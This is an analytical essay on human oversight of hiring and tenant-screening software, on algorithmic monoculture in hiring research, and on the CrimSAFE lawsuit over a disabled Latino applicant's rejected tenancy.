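Rosen, Garboden and Cossyleon interviewed 157 landlords and property managers in Baltimore, Cleveland, Dallas and Washington, DC, according to the National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Racial Stereotypes Pervade Tenant Screening Processes* (2021). In So's summary of their findings, large landlords were more likely to rely on screening software and formal rules, while small ones relied more on "gut checks" and informal relationships with tenants. Among landlords with one to five units, 44% checked credit, 59%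 checked evictions and 56% checked criminal records.

A small landlord can easily overrule a report, but the outcome isn't necessarily fairer. Rosen and her colleagues found that applicants often had to present themselves as exceptions to racial stereotypes to be seen as good tenants. At a large company, formal rules may leave the leasing agent less room to act on prejudice, but also to forgive a dismissed case. She may not see the record at all, as with WinnResidential's leasing staff in the CrimSAFE dispute.

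Landlords may also prefer to leave the decision to the software. According to So, independent landlords interviewed by the researcher Anna Reosti wanted as much discretion as possible over their property, but also wanted screening companies to decide for them because screening took time and money.

### Why review fails

Lack of time is the most obvious reason reviewers don't correct the software. A recruiter with hundreds of applications has a strong incentive to rely on the label instead of reading them. But in So's study, landlords had to spend at least a minute on each report, and the details still did not help people whose eviction cases had failed. Reviewers also need to understand what they are reading. When So examined 25 sample reports from 20 screening companies, he found that many had incomplete records or empty fields, and that some used unexplained jargon, so even a landlord who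 read such a report carefully might not learn how a case ended.

Employees may also be reluctant to overrule a system their employer has chosen. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw their role as representing their employer's views and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI. Recruiters also risk more blame for overriding the software than for following it. If a recruiter interviews someone marked "low" and the person turns out badly, her manager can see that she ignored the warning. If she accepts a wrong "low" label, the good candidate works somewhere else and nobody finds out the label was wrong.

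A recruiter who sees only a shortlist can remove people from it but can't put anyone back, and has little chance to learn from the software's mistakes because the people it missed never appear. Good software may make recruiters worse at correcting it. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

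### What would make review real

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* concludes that having a person in the process is weak evidence of control unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. When the software rejects an applicant, someone would have to open the file before the rejection goes out, understand the reasons for the score, and be able to advance the applicant without giving more justification than a rejection requires.

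An employer that can't read every file can still check a sample. Suppose the software marks 900 of 1,000 applicants "low". A recruiter could read 50 of those files, chosen at random and mixed with others, with the labels hidden. At two minutes each, the 50 would take less than two hours. If she wanted to interview five of them, she would probably want to interview around 90 of the 900, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Hiding the labels matters because Wilson and colleagues' participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates until they saw a biased recommendation.

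Counting overrides is less informative, because recruiters who rarely overrule the software may be deferring to it or may be agreeing with it when it is right, and frequent overrides may make things worse. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a 2018 study in which Hoffman and colleagues found that managers at 15 service-sector firms who appeared to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. Employers therefore also need to know how the people they hired performed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, lists later job performance as one outcome in its example of software that scores recorded interviews.

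### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms and found that people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies require. He concluded that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because they create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. If something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who was supposed to catch it.

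Green proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. A private landlord has no comparable duty to seek public approval, but Green's criticism of how blame is assigned applies well to screening software. An employer who says that the recruiter decides is assigning responsibility to someone who may have had only two minutes and a coloured label to go on.

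The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and explicitly mentions automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But mentioning the bias does not remove it. Gaudeul and colleagues warned their participants that one model could lead them to discriminate, and the model still influenced their choices.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures show it should be designed better. At Jobindex, people improved on the software's list, and they could search the whole database instead of just approving what the software offered. Without them, the selection would have been less balanced. Oversight also has purposes besides accuracy. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects it with accountability and empathy, and an applicant with an unusual history may need someone to listen to their explanation.

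The reply shows that human review can be useful, but it doesn't establish the vendors' general claim that a human decides. Kaya and Bogers could show what the recruiters contributed only because Jobindex had logged which candidates the recruiters saw, clicked on and contacted. If an employer claims that a human decides, a court or regulator could ask for the same figures.

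## When many employers use the same software

An employer can tell from its logs whether its own recruiters correct the software, but not whether other employers have turned down the same people. Many employers share a vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 HireVue was supplying hiring algorithms to more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and to eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

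An applicant rejected because of one employer's odd criterion can try the next employer. But if all the employers use software that applies that criterion, the next one will probably reject her for the same reason. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mentions the case of Kyle Behm, publicized by the writer Cathy O'Neil. After employers repeatedly rejected him, Behm learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition.

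### Ten employers, one ranking

Suppose the same 100 people apply to ten employers, and each employer interviews 20 of them, for a total of 200 interviews. If the employers choose independently, a typical applicant has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of getting no interview. If all ten use the same ranking, they interview the same 20 people ten times each, and the other 80 get no interviews.

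| How the ten employers rank applicants | Share with no interview |
|---|---|
| Ten independent rankings | 11% |
| Five employers share a ranking, five rank independently | 26% |
| Two independent rankings, each shared by five employers | 64% |
| One ranking shared by all ten | 80% |

Real cases lie between the extremes, because employers that share a vendor still post different jobs, choose different settings and attract different applicants. Workday's match score depends on the employer's posting, so Derek Mobley's more than 100 rejections don't necessarily reflect a single ranking.

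The 11% is also too low a benchmark for real applicants, because employers that decide separately still agree about some people. If half the applicants have a 35% chance at each employer and the other half have a 5% chance, the average is still 20%, but about 31% of applicants get no interview.

### How a better ranking can produce worse hires

Using the same software can also hurt employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that two employers can both end up hiring weaker candidates after adopting the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters.

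In the model, two employers each have one vacancy. Every candidate has a true value, the same for both employers, and accepts any offer. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The employers then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking.

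The theorem holds under two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each ranking must be better on average than its second choice. The employer that hires second must also do better when the first employer uses a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Then, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each employer would choose whatever the other did, even though both would do better if both kept their recruiters.

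In a small example of how this happens, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard way to represent ranking errors, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Here that factor is 2 for a recruiter and 2.15 for the algorithm, so the recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 59%. The table gives the average value of the person an employer hires.

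| | Other employer uses a recruiter | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This employer uses a recruiter | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| This employer uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both employers adopt it and get 1.233, less than the 1.241 they would have got with two recruiters. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both employers, whereas a second recruiter might have noticed her. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with two recruiters.

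The loss is less than 1% here, and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. A sufficiently accurate algorithm eliminates the loss. Under some models of ranking errors, independent rankings have no advantage. The theorem shows that software that improves one employer's hiring may not improve everyone's, but it gives little reason to expect a large drop in quality.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) found a potentially much larger effect in a model with many employers. If each employer evaluates candidates separately, together they hire almost only the best, even when each evaluation is unreliable. A strong candidate needs just one employer to score her highly, and with enough employers, one almost certainly will. This result assumes that very large scoring errors are rare.

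In the same model, shared evaluation also has some benefits for applicants. Anyone who gets an offer gets one from every employer and can take the job she likes most. Sending out more applications also helps less, which is fairer to people who can't apply everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated job markets. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all employers used the same language model.

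### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known moral case against monoculture in 2022. They first argued that a single employer does not wrong applicants merely by using an arbitrary criterion. The employer mainly harms itself, and it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of her race does wrong her, but not because the criterion is arbitrary.

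They judge differently when the same criterion shuts a person out of much of the job market. Losing that many opportunities is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion has none, because it doesn't help the employers either. A criterion that predicts good work has some justification, but the benefit to employers may not be enough if the exclusion is very broad.

This argument also applies to people whom discrimination law does not protect. If widely used software misreads two-column résumés, the people it rejects may be of every age, race and sex. The impact ratios could all be close to 1 even though every employer using the software rejected the same applicants.

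Hedden and Raghavan object that monoculture does not reduce the number of jobs. If ten employers with one vacancy each share a ranking, ten people still get hired, because the first employer takes the top candidate, the second takes the next, and so on. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an extra interview is worth little to someone who doesn't get a job, though they accept that it can provide practice and encouragement.

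This is a good answer to the fear that shared software will cause mass unemployment. In the earlier example, the 80 people without interviews would not all have found work under separate rankings. But Creel and Hellman can still object to who loses and why. Peng and Garg also held the number of jobs constant, and found that a shared evaluation is more likely than separate ones to exclude applicants whom employers would have hired had they known the applicants' true value. These applicants lose because of a scoring error, and applying elsewhere doesn't help them.

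Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that the same people would lose year after year, since good software should respond to new qualifications and recent work. That is a fair point, but it helps a rejected applicant only if the software measures something she can change before she next applies. They also point out that separate rankings can exclude someone repeatedly. If one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the two jobs. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, B loses again.

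Their argument about fairness has a similar limit. They say that unequally qualified candidates need not all have a chance, and that giving the job to the best one may be fairer than a lottery. That holds if the ranking is accurate, but it doesn't justify rejecting someone over the layout of her résumé, which has nothing to do with merit. They argue more convincingly that bias may be easier to find and remove in one shared algorithm than in dozens of separate ones.

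### Measurements of correlated rejection

Most early work on monoculture was theoretical. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by some of the researchers who later wrote *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used résumé screening as its main example. It hypothesized that systems with shared components would produce more uniform outcomes for each person. To test this in hiring, researchers have to follow the same applicants across employers, and usually only a vendor has the records to do that.

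Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records from the vendor pymetrics, covering about 3.4 million people who submitted 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. On average, the models marked 41.8% of applications "do not recommend". The researchers treated this as a rejection because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read.

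Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If the decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at the average rate, those figures would be only about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate in their own comparison, and also found significantly more people rejected for every position than independence would predict. The 10% figure is more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

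Employers shared the same model in 42 cases, but few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Most of the correlation therefore came from different models scoring the same games. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results in the meantime. Someone who played badly because she was ill could be rejected for several jobs before she could play again.

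The researchers contrasted this with the large US companies that received fictitious applications from Kline, Rose and Walters. Those employers' decisions fitted the independent benchmark well, which Bommasani and colleagues took as a sign that the extra correlation may be distinctive to centralised screening software. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which left few strong or weak applicants for employers to agree about. Real applicants vary much more, and human recruiters might well reject the same ones repeatedly. The pymetrics data include no independent measure of applicants' quality, so we can't tell from them how much of the correlation reflects differences in quality.

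The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants with usable results. But an applicant who applied only to jobs connected to her own through shared applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Combining data from many employers can also hide racial disparities. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of individual positions had a statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants, although only 40% of applicants in the data had stated their race.

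Language models may make similar errors even when employers buy them from different companies. Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five developers rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and compared a quarter of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between these departures was about 0.65, and it was higher for more accurate models. Some of this correlation may reflect mistakes by the human raters, since models that correctly disagreed with a person would also appear to share an error.

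In one simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the applicants left out were probably poor candidates for the job. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be even more alike if more accurate models continue to be more similar.

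### What the remedies would cost

In a later version of the moral argument, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it, Creel holds that people whom every employer excludes can reasonably reject the system if a feasible alternative would exclude fewer people without imposing much burden. The strength of the objection then depends on how burdensome the alternatives are.

Her preferred remedy is for individual employers to add some randomness. In the example with 100 applicants and ten employers, each employer could interview the top 15 and draw the last five places by lot from those ranked 16th to 25th. Everyone in the draw would have a 50% chance at each employer and would almost certainly get an interview somewhere. Each employer would give up little, because on average only two or three of its 20 interviews would go to people below the old cutoff, and such small differences in score may mean little.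 But 75 people would still get no interviews, compared with 80 before.

A wider lottery gives more people an interview, but it also gives more places to lower-ranked applicants. If each employer drew all 20 places from the top 50, about half the applicants would get no interview, but an average of 12 of the 20 places would go to people below the old cutoff. Each employer would also have to run its own draw, since a single draw by the vendor would give every employer the same list again. Randomness also makes discrimination harder to detect, because two applications that differed only in a birth date, like those Wendy Pincus sent to iTutorGroup, could get different answers by chance.

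Creel and Hellman suggested keeping several models of about equal accuracy and choosing one at random for each decision. Equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people, so this could spread the errors without lowering the average quality of hires. Random choice would help less if the models had similar weaknesses, as the language models did. Employers could also use different models, but some would have to accept a less accurate one. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, employers made better hires with the latest model from each developer than with models picked at random, even though the latest models agreed with each other more.

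Hedden and Raghavan propose combining many algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this produced better hires than either separate algorithms or an ordinary shared one. The combined algorithm would need all the information the separate ones used, which may be too expensive to collect. Every employer would also get the same ranking, so there would be fewer errors, but the remaining ones would fall on the same people.

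Employers have their own reason to look further down the list. If all ten interview the same 20 people, many of their offers will go to candidates who take another job. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that outcomes can improve greatly when employers take this competition into account instead of simply interviewing the top scorers. But an employer would need some idea of what its competitors were doing, and the lowest-ranked applicants might still get nothing.

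Creel and Hellman also suggested making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring in a sector. Breaking up a vendor would not be enough if its successors trained similar models on similar data. To find out whether those models rejected the same people, regulators would need records that link applicants across employers, which raises privacy concerns. Bommasani and colleagues got such records because pymetrics agreed to share them. They fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

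## CrimSAFE: a rejection the leasing office could not look behind

CrimSAFE, sold by CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (now SafeRent Solutions), checks rental applicants for criminal records. It let each landlord decide which offences counted and for how many years. In April 2016 the software flagged a severely disabled man over a minor theft charge, and his mother's landlord refused to let him move in with her. The leasing office could not see what the charge was. His mother later sued the vendor, and almost ten years after the rejection a federal appeals court held that the vendor had not caused it.

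### Fourteen months to move in

Mikhail Arroyo, who is Latino, suffered a brain injury in July 2015 that left him unable to walk, talk or look after himself. By April 2016 he was well enough to leave a nursing home and live with his mother, Carmen Arroyo. A court had appointed her his conservator, with legal authority to act for him. She rented a one-bedroom flat at ArtSpace Windham, a building in Connecticut, and asked to move to a two-bedroom flat there with her son. The building's manager, WinnResidential, which managed more than 120,000 homes across the country, had to approve him as a tenant.

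On 26 April the on-site property manager entered Mikhail's details into CrimSAFE, which almost instantly returned "Record(s) Found". She told Carmen that the landlord had turned him down and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's findings in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). The landlord's adverse action notice never reached the family.

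Carmen did not learn until December that the reason was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania from the year before her son's accident. She sent his medical history to the court there, and in April 2017 she heard that the state had withdrawn the charge. By then she had also filed a complaint against the landlord with Connecticut's human rights commission, with help from the nonprofit Connecticut Fair Housing Center. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail in June 2017, ten days after the commission held a hearing. It then paid $50,000 to settle the complaint and agreed to train its staff in fair housing law.

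The rejection may not explain the whole delay, because nobody proved at the later trial that a two-bedroom flat was free before November 2016, when Carmen moved into one without her son.

### What the landlord set and what the software did

CoreLogic's database held more than half a billion criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions. The company sorted offences into 36 categories, largely following the FBI's system, and split each category into felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. For each of the 144 resulting combinations, the landlord set a lookback period, the number of years a record of that type would count against an applicant. The landlord could set up to 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge. Seven years is also the longest the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets a screening company report a charge that did not lead to a conviction.

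When a leasing agent submitted a name, the software looked for matching records, worked out the category, severity and age of each one, and compared its age with the number of years the landlord had entered for that kind of record. If a landlord entered ten years for felony theft convictions, two for lesser theft convictions and zero for charges, an applicant with a three-year-old shoplifting conviction would pass, and so would someone awaiting trial for theft. WinnResidential had entered three years for pending theft charges, according to CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions (2024), so Mikhail's 2014 charge counted. He would have passed if WinnResidential had entered one year.

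A landlord could still accept someone the software had flagged. But if nobody looked into the flag, each cell worked as a knock-out rule.

The filter cleared many applicants who had records, and landlords never had to read those records. CoreLogic also sold an unfiltered product, CrimCHECK, which reported a record for 14% of applicants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found that CrimSAFE flagged 6% of the same applicants over the same period. In 2018, CrimSAFE returned 1,568 of the 27,688 records available for WinnResidential's applicants.

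CoreLogic argued from these figures that CrimSAFE mainly helped people get housing. It may have helped those 80 applicants, but how much depends on what their landlords would have done without it. A landlord who rejected anyone with a record would have turned all 80 away, while one who read each record might have accepted most of them. The figures also don't show how landlords treated the 60 people the software flagged.

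### How the judgement disappeared

CrimSAFE offered two versions of its results. One gave details such as the offence, the date and the outcome of the case, and the other showed only that disqualifying records existed. New users got the full version by default. WinnResidential changed this setting for its on-site staff, so only senior managers could see the details. An executive explained that on-site staff might want to approve someone for personal reasons, such as leasing commissions, and that someone more senior should make the decision.

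That was a reasonable worry, and the arrangement could have worked if each flag had sent the file to a senior manager. The report on Mikhail included an instruction to "verify the applicability of these records to your applicant" and follow the landlord's own policies. But the property manager couldn't see the records, so she couldn't verify them, and she treated the flag as a rejection.

| Step | Who controlled it | What happened to Mikhail |
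|---|---|---|
| Sorting offences into categories | CoreLogic | His charge counted as theft |
| Choosing the lookback period | WinnResidential | Three years for pending theft charges |
| Finding and dating the record | CoreLogic's software | It found the 2014 charge |
| Choosing who saw the details | WinnResidential | On-site staff saw only the flag |
| Accepting or rejecting | WinnResidential | The property manager turned him down |

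Carmen then had trouble getting an explanation from either company. The landlord's staff referred her to CoreLogic, but according to the landlord's adverse action notice, CoreLogic had not made the decision and could not give specific reasons for it. WinnResidential later told the human rights commission that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" and trusted the results it received.

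WinnResidential's executives had access to the full record. The Center's lawyers said nobody at the company ever opened it to reconsider the application, even after a regional manager raised the matter with the vice presidents. Someone there evidently found out what the charge was, though, because WinnResidential told Carmen about it in December, according to the Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026).

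On 4 April 2016, the federal housing department issued guidance that landlords could not justify rejecting people merely because of past arrests that led to no conviction. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the guidance eleven days before Mikhail's rejection. Three weeks after the rejection, WinnResidential dropped the rule that had excluded him by changing its settings so that almost no pending charges counted, including those for theft. It admitted at trial that it could have screened him again in May 2016 and approved him, according to CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Nobody ran the check again, and he waited another 13 months.

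The flag effectively decided Mikhail's application. Without it he would have passed the criminal check, and nobody with the power to overrule it looked at his record before the landlord turned him down. It is harder to say whose decision it was, because the software applied the settings the landlord had chosen.

### What CoreLogic told its customers

CoreLogic suggested in its marketing that the software would make the leasing decision. In a proposal from August 2015, less than nine months before Mikhail applied, the company promised that CrimSAFE "relieves your staff from the burden of interpreting criminal search results" and would instead deliver "an accept/decline leasing decision". CoreLogic also told WinnResidential in the proposal that customers who automated their decisions could hide the full reports from on-site staff, according to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's *Principal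 Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants, Cross-Appellees* (2023). CoreLogic later changed the default message from "decline" to "Record(s) Found", which one trial witness called "a soft way of saying 'you're declined.'"

Some evidence favored CoreLogic. Its contracts made landlords solely responsible for obeying the law. CoreLogic trained landlords' staff to consult the landlord's policies when the software found a record, and advised each landlord to choose someone to receive the details. A landlord could record an acceptance even when the software had flagged the applicant. When landlords asked how long their lookback periods should be, CoreLogic's managers described what other landlords had chosen but told them the choice was theirs.

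Judge Vanessa Bryant, who tried the case without a jury in 2022, found this evidence more persuasive. She noted that much of the "decline" wording came from older material. WinnResidential's regional manager testified that he believed CrimSAFE decided who qualified. She did not find him credible, because he remembered little and a more senior colleague contradicted him. In her view, no landlord could reasonably have believed that CoreLogic was making its housing decisions.

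The default setting is good evidence that CoreLogic did not force anyone to hide records, but weaker evidence of why landlords bought the product. A landlord who wanted to read every record could buy CrimCHECK, which was cheaper. CrimSAFE's advantage was that it gave staff less to read, and it could save them even more work if they accepted its flags without checking them.

Another feature let landlords have CrimSAFE email adverse action notices to applicants after a delay. The notice went out unless the landlord canceled it, so a landlord could reject people without reviewing them. Judge Bryant, however, thought the delay gave landlords time to assess the applicant. WinnResidential used this feature for a time, but not at Mikhail's building.

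### Why the vendor won

The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to refuse to rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race, national origin or certain other traits. Carmen Arroyo and the Center sued CoreLogic in 2018, mainly for disparate impact. They argued that screening by criminal records disproportionately excludes Black and Hispanic applicants, and that much of what CrimSAFE reported was too old or too minor to justify the disparity.

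A disparate impact claim under the Act has three stages. The plaintiff must show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect. The defendant can then show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that purpose.

To support their claims, the plaintiffs' experts presented statistics on each of Connecticut's rental markets. One testified that people with a criminal record who avoid arrest for about five to nine years become roughly as unlikely to offend as people with no record. The plaintiffs proposed that CoreLogic stop flagging convictions more than nine years old and charges without a conviction, and that it include the underlying records with every flag.

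Judge Bryant did not rule on that evidence because she decided that CoreLogic's connection with the rejection was too "tenuous" for the Act to apply to the company. The case therefore left open whether CrimSAFE unjustifiably excluded Black or Hispanic applicants.

The Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Connecticut, New York and Vermont, upheld the result on 20 February 2026 but for different reasons. It held that the Act exempts no class of defendant, so a screening company can be liable even though it is not the landlord. Courts have also allowed claims against banks, towns and estate agents. Carmen Arroyo lost because she had not proved that CoreLogic's conduct was the proximate cause of the rejection, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold the company liable.

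The Second Circuit relied on Bank of America v. Miami, a 2017 Supreme Court decision that requires a direct relation between the defendant's conduct and the injury, even if the harm was foreseeable. Liability generally stops at the first step in the chain of events. If a leasing agent turns away a family because they are Hispanic, the family loses the home at that first step. CoreLogic supplied software, and the landlord then chose which records counted, who could see them and whether to accept the applicant. The court considered those choices the cause of the rejection.

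The result depends partly on where the causal chain begins. The court began with CoreLogic supplying the software, so everything WinnResidential did with it came afterwards. The plaintiffs began with the report on Mikhail. WinnResidential had chosen its settings long before then, so only the property manager's response came between the report and the rejection. She had no details to consider and turned him down. Starting with the report makes CoreLogic's role look far more direct, although the landlord's employee still took the last step.

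The Center also argued that the flag itself harmed applicants, whatever the landlord did next. Applicants without a flag passed the criminal check automatically, while flagged applicants had to persuade someone to make an exception, which made housing harder for them to get. The court replied that countless actions make housing harder to get and that the Act does not cover all of them. It also rejected the argument that CoreLogic should have left out old records and charges without convictions. Federal law allowed the company to report these records, and the court concluded that giving them to a landlord did not in itself violate the Fair Housing Act.

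### The cat's paw argument

The plaintiffs also had a "cat's paw" argument for connecting CoreLogic with the landlord's decision. In employment law, a cat's paw is a decision-maker who unknowingly carries out someone else's bias.

The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Staub was a hospital technician who also served in the military reserve. His supervisors resented his military duties and made complaints about him that he said were false. An executive who did not share their hostility reviewed his personnel file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that her decision did not automatically break the link between the supervisors' bias and the firing. If she took their biased report into account, the hospital could still be liable.

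The Center argued that CoreLogic's link to the rejection was even stronger than the link in Staub's case, because the executive there had reviewed Staub's file, while WinnResidential's property manager had nothing to review. Even if a senior manager had looked at Mikhail's record, the flag would have marked him as someone the landlord's policy excluded.

The Second Circuit answered that the theory applies when a decision-maker acts as "a mere conduit" for another person's bias. CoreLogic had given WinnResidential accurate information based on which records the landlord itself had chosen as relevant. Even if those screening policies were discriminatory, they "did not originate with CoreLogic".

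This is the strongest part of the ruling. Staub's supervisors made the accusation and held the bias behind it. In Mikhail's case the software carried out the landlord's policy, so CrimSAFE, if anything, was the conduit. The property manager's failure to think about the flag is a serious criticism of WinnResidential, but the three-year rule was still the landlord's, not CoreLogic's.

### The case for holding the vendor liable

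A company can be liable for discrimination even when it is carrying out someone else's policy. The Center cited a 1974 case, *Jeanty v. McKey & Poague*, about a property management company that refused Black tenants. The owner's wishes did not excuse the company, because it had performed the discriminatory acts itself. The Center argued that CoreLogic was doing the same job with software, because it searched for the records, classified them, worked out their age and determined who met the landlord's rules. Derek Mobley's claim that Workday acted as employers' agent rests on a similar idea.

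One weakness in the comparison is that the property managers turned tenants away themselves, while CoreLogic reported a match and left the landlord to respond. Judge Bryant also found no agency relationship between the companies, and their contract expressly disclaimed one. The Center replied that a contract can't settle whether an agency relationship exists, and that CoreLogic was responsible for its own conduct either way.

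The federal government supported the plaintiffs on the law in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023. The brief compared screening companies with property insurers, which courts had already found could be liable under the Act. A federal appeals court had reasoned in a home insurance case: "No insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". A lender could waive its insurance requirement, just as a landlord could ignore a screening report, but that did not protect the insurer. The government argued that a favourable background check had likewise become a condition of getting a home. It has since turned against disparate impact in employment.

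The Second Circuit should have answered this argument more fully. It cited insurance cases to show that companies other than landlords can be liable, but did not compare insurers with screening companies when it turned to causation. One plausible difference is that an insurer applies its own rules about whom to cover, while CrimSAFE applied the landlord's. That would explain why CoreLogic won, but it would also make a vendor that sets its own pass mark look much more like an insurer.

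The government also pointed out that CoreLogic's business depended on its reports influencing landlords, who would otherwise have little reason to buy them. It wanted Judge Bryant to examine how often WinnResidential departed from CrimSAFE's results and how other landlords used them. CoreLogic told the appeals court that its customers often accepted people the software had flagged. The frequency matters because a landlord who accepts one flagged applicant in three is much more likely to be reading the files than one who accepts one in a thousand.

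Each side also has a practical argument. CoreLogic had more than 20 customers in Connecticut. If only landlords are liable, applicants may have to challenge them one at a time, whereas removing charges without convictions from the software would have changed screening for all those customers at once. But a vendor liable for every customer's settings might stop selling filters and hand over all the records. Landlords would then see a record for 14% of applicants instead of 6%, and some would reject people whom the filter now clears.

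### Who can sue, and who can see the record

The appeal also made such cases harder to bring. The Second Circuit ruled that the Center had no standing, the legal right to bring a case, because CoreLogic had not directly injured it. The Center had argued that CrimSAFE frustrated its mission and forced it to divert staff and money. But in a 2024 case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the Supreme Court had held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by using its resources to oppose something. In an earlier case, a housing group could sue a landlord who gave it false information because this interfered with its own counselling service. The Second Circuit found no such interference with the Center's work.

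Five months after the hearing, the Center tried to withdraw its claims. The court refused, partly because withdrawing so late would not save anyone time or money, and ruled against the Center.

The Arroyos are Latino, so the Center was the only plaintiff bringing the claim on behalf of Black applicants, and that claim ended when the Center's part in the case did. Groups that mainly do advocacy will now find it harder to sue a screening company in their own name. They can still help a rejected applicant sue, but the applicant must first learn which company screened them and what it reported. Carmen Arroyo needed eight months to find out about the charge.

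She had asked CoreLogic for her son's file the day after the rejection. In June 2016 she sent an incomplete form with a copy of her conservatorship certificate. The certificate was invalid without the court's impressed seal, which did not show on the copy. In September CoreLogic told her that it needed a power of attorney from Mikhail, which he was legally unable to give. In November it dropped this demand and asked for a certificate with a visible seal. She faxed another copy the next day, but the seal did not show on that one either, and she did not answer CoreLogic's three follow-up messages.

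Judge Bryant held that CoreLogic had wilfully violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act by making an impossible demand for more than four months, and awarded Mikhail $4,000. The Second Circuit reversed. It concluded that Carmen had not shown that the earlier demand kept her from getting the file, because she had not supplied a valid certificate even after CoreLogic explained what it needed.

The court accepted that a late disclosure could cause real harm, because an earlier one would have let her get the charge dismissed sooner. Yet CoreLogic ultimately faced no consequences for its mistake. The ruling is defensible on causation, but it gives a vendor little reason to explain its requirements clearly the first time. The court also rejected the family's disability discrimination claims over the file, noting that no other conservator had ever asked CoreLogic for a file.

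### If the vendor sets the criteria

The ruling does not protect every screening company. The Second Circuit treated proximate cause as a question of fact and asked only whether Judge Bryant had made a clear error. A judge who heard different evidence, such as testimony that a landlord never overruled its software, could reach a different conclusion. Federal appeals courts in other parts of the country are also free to interpret the law differently.

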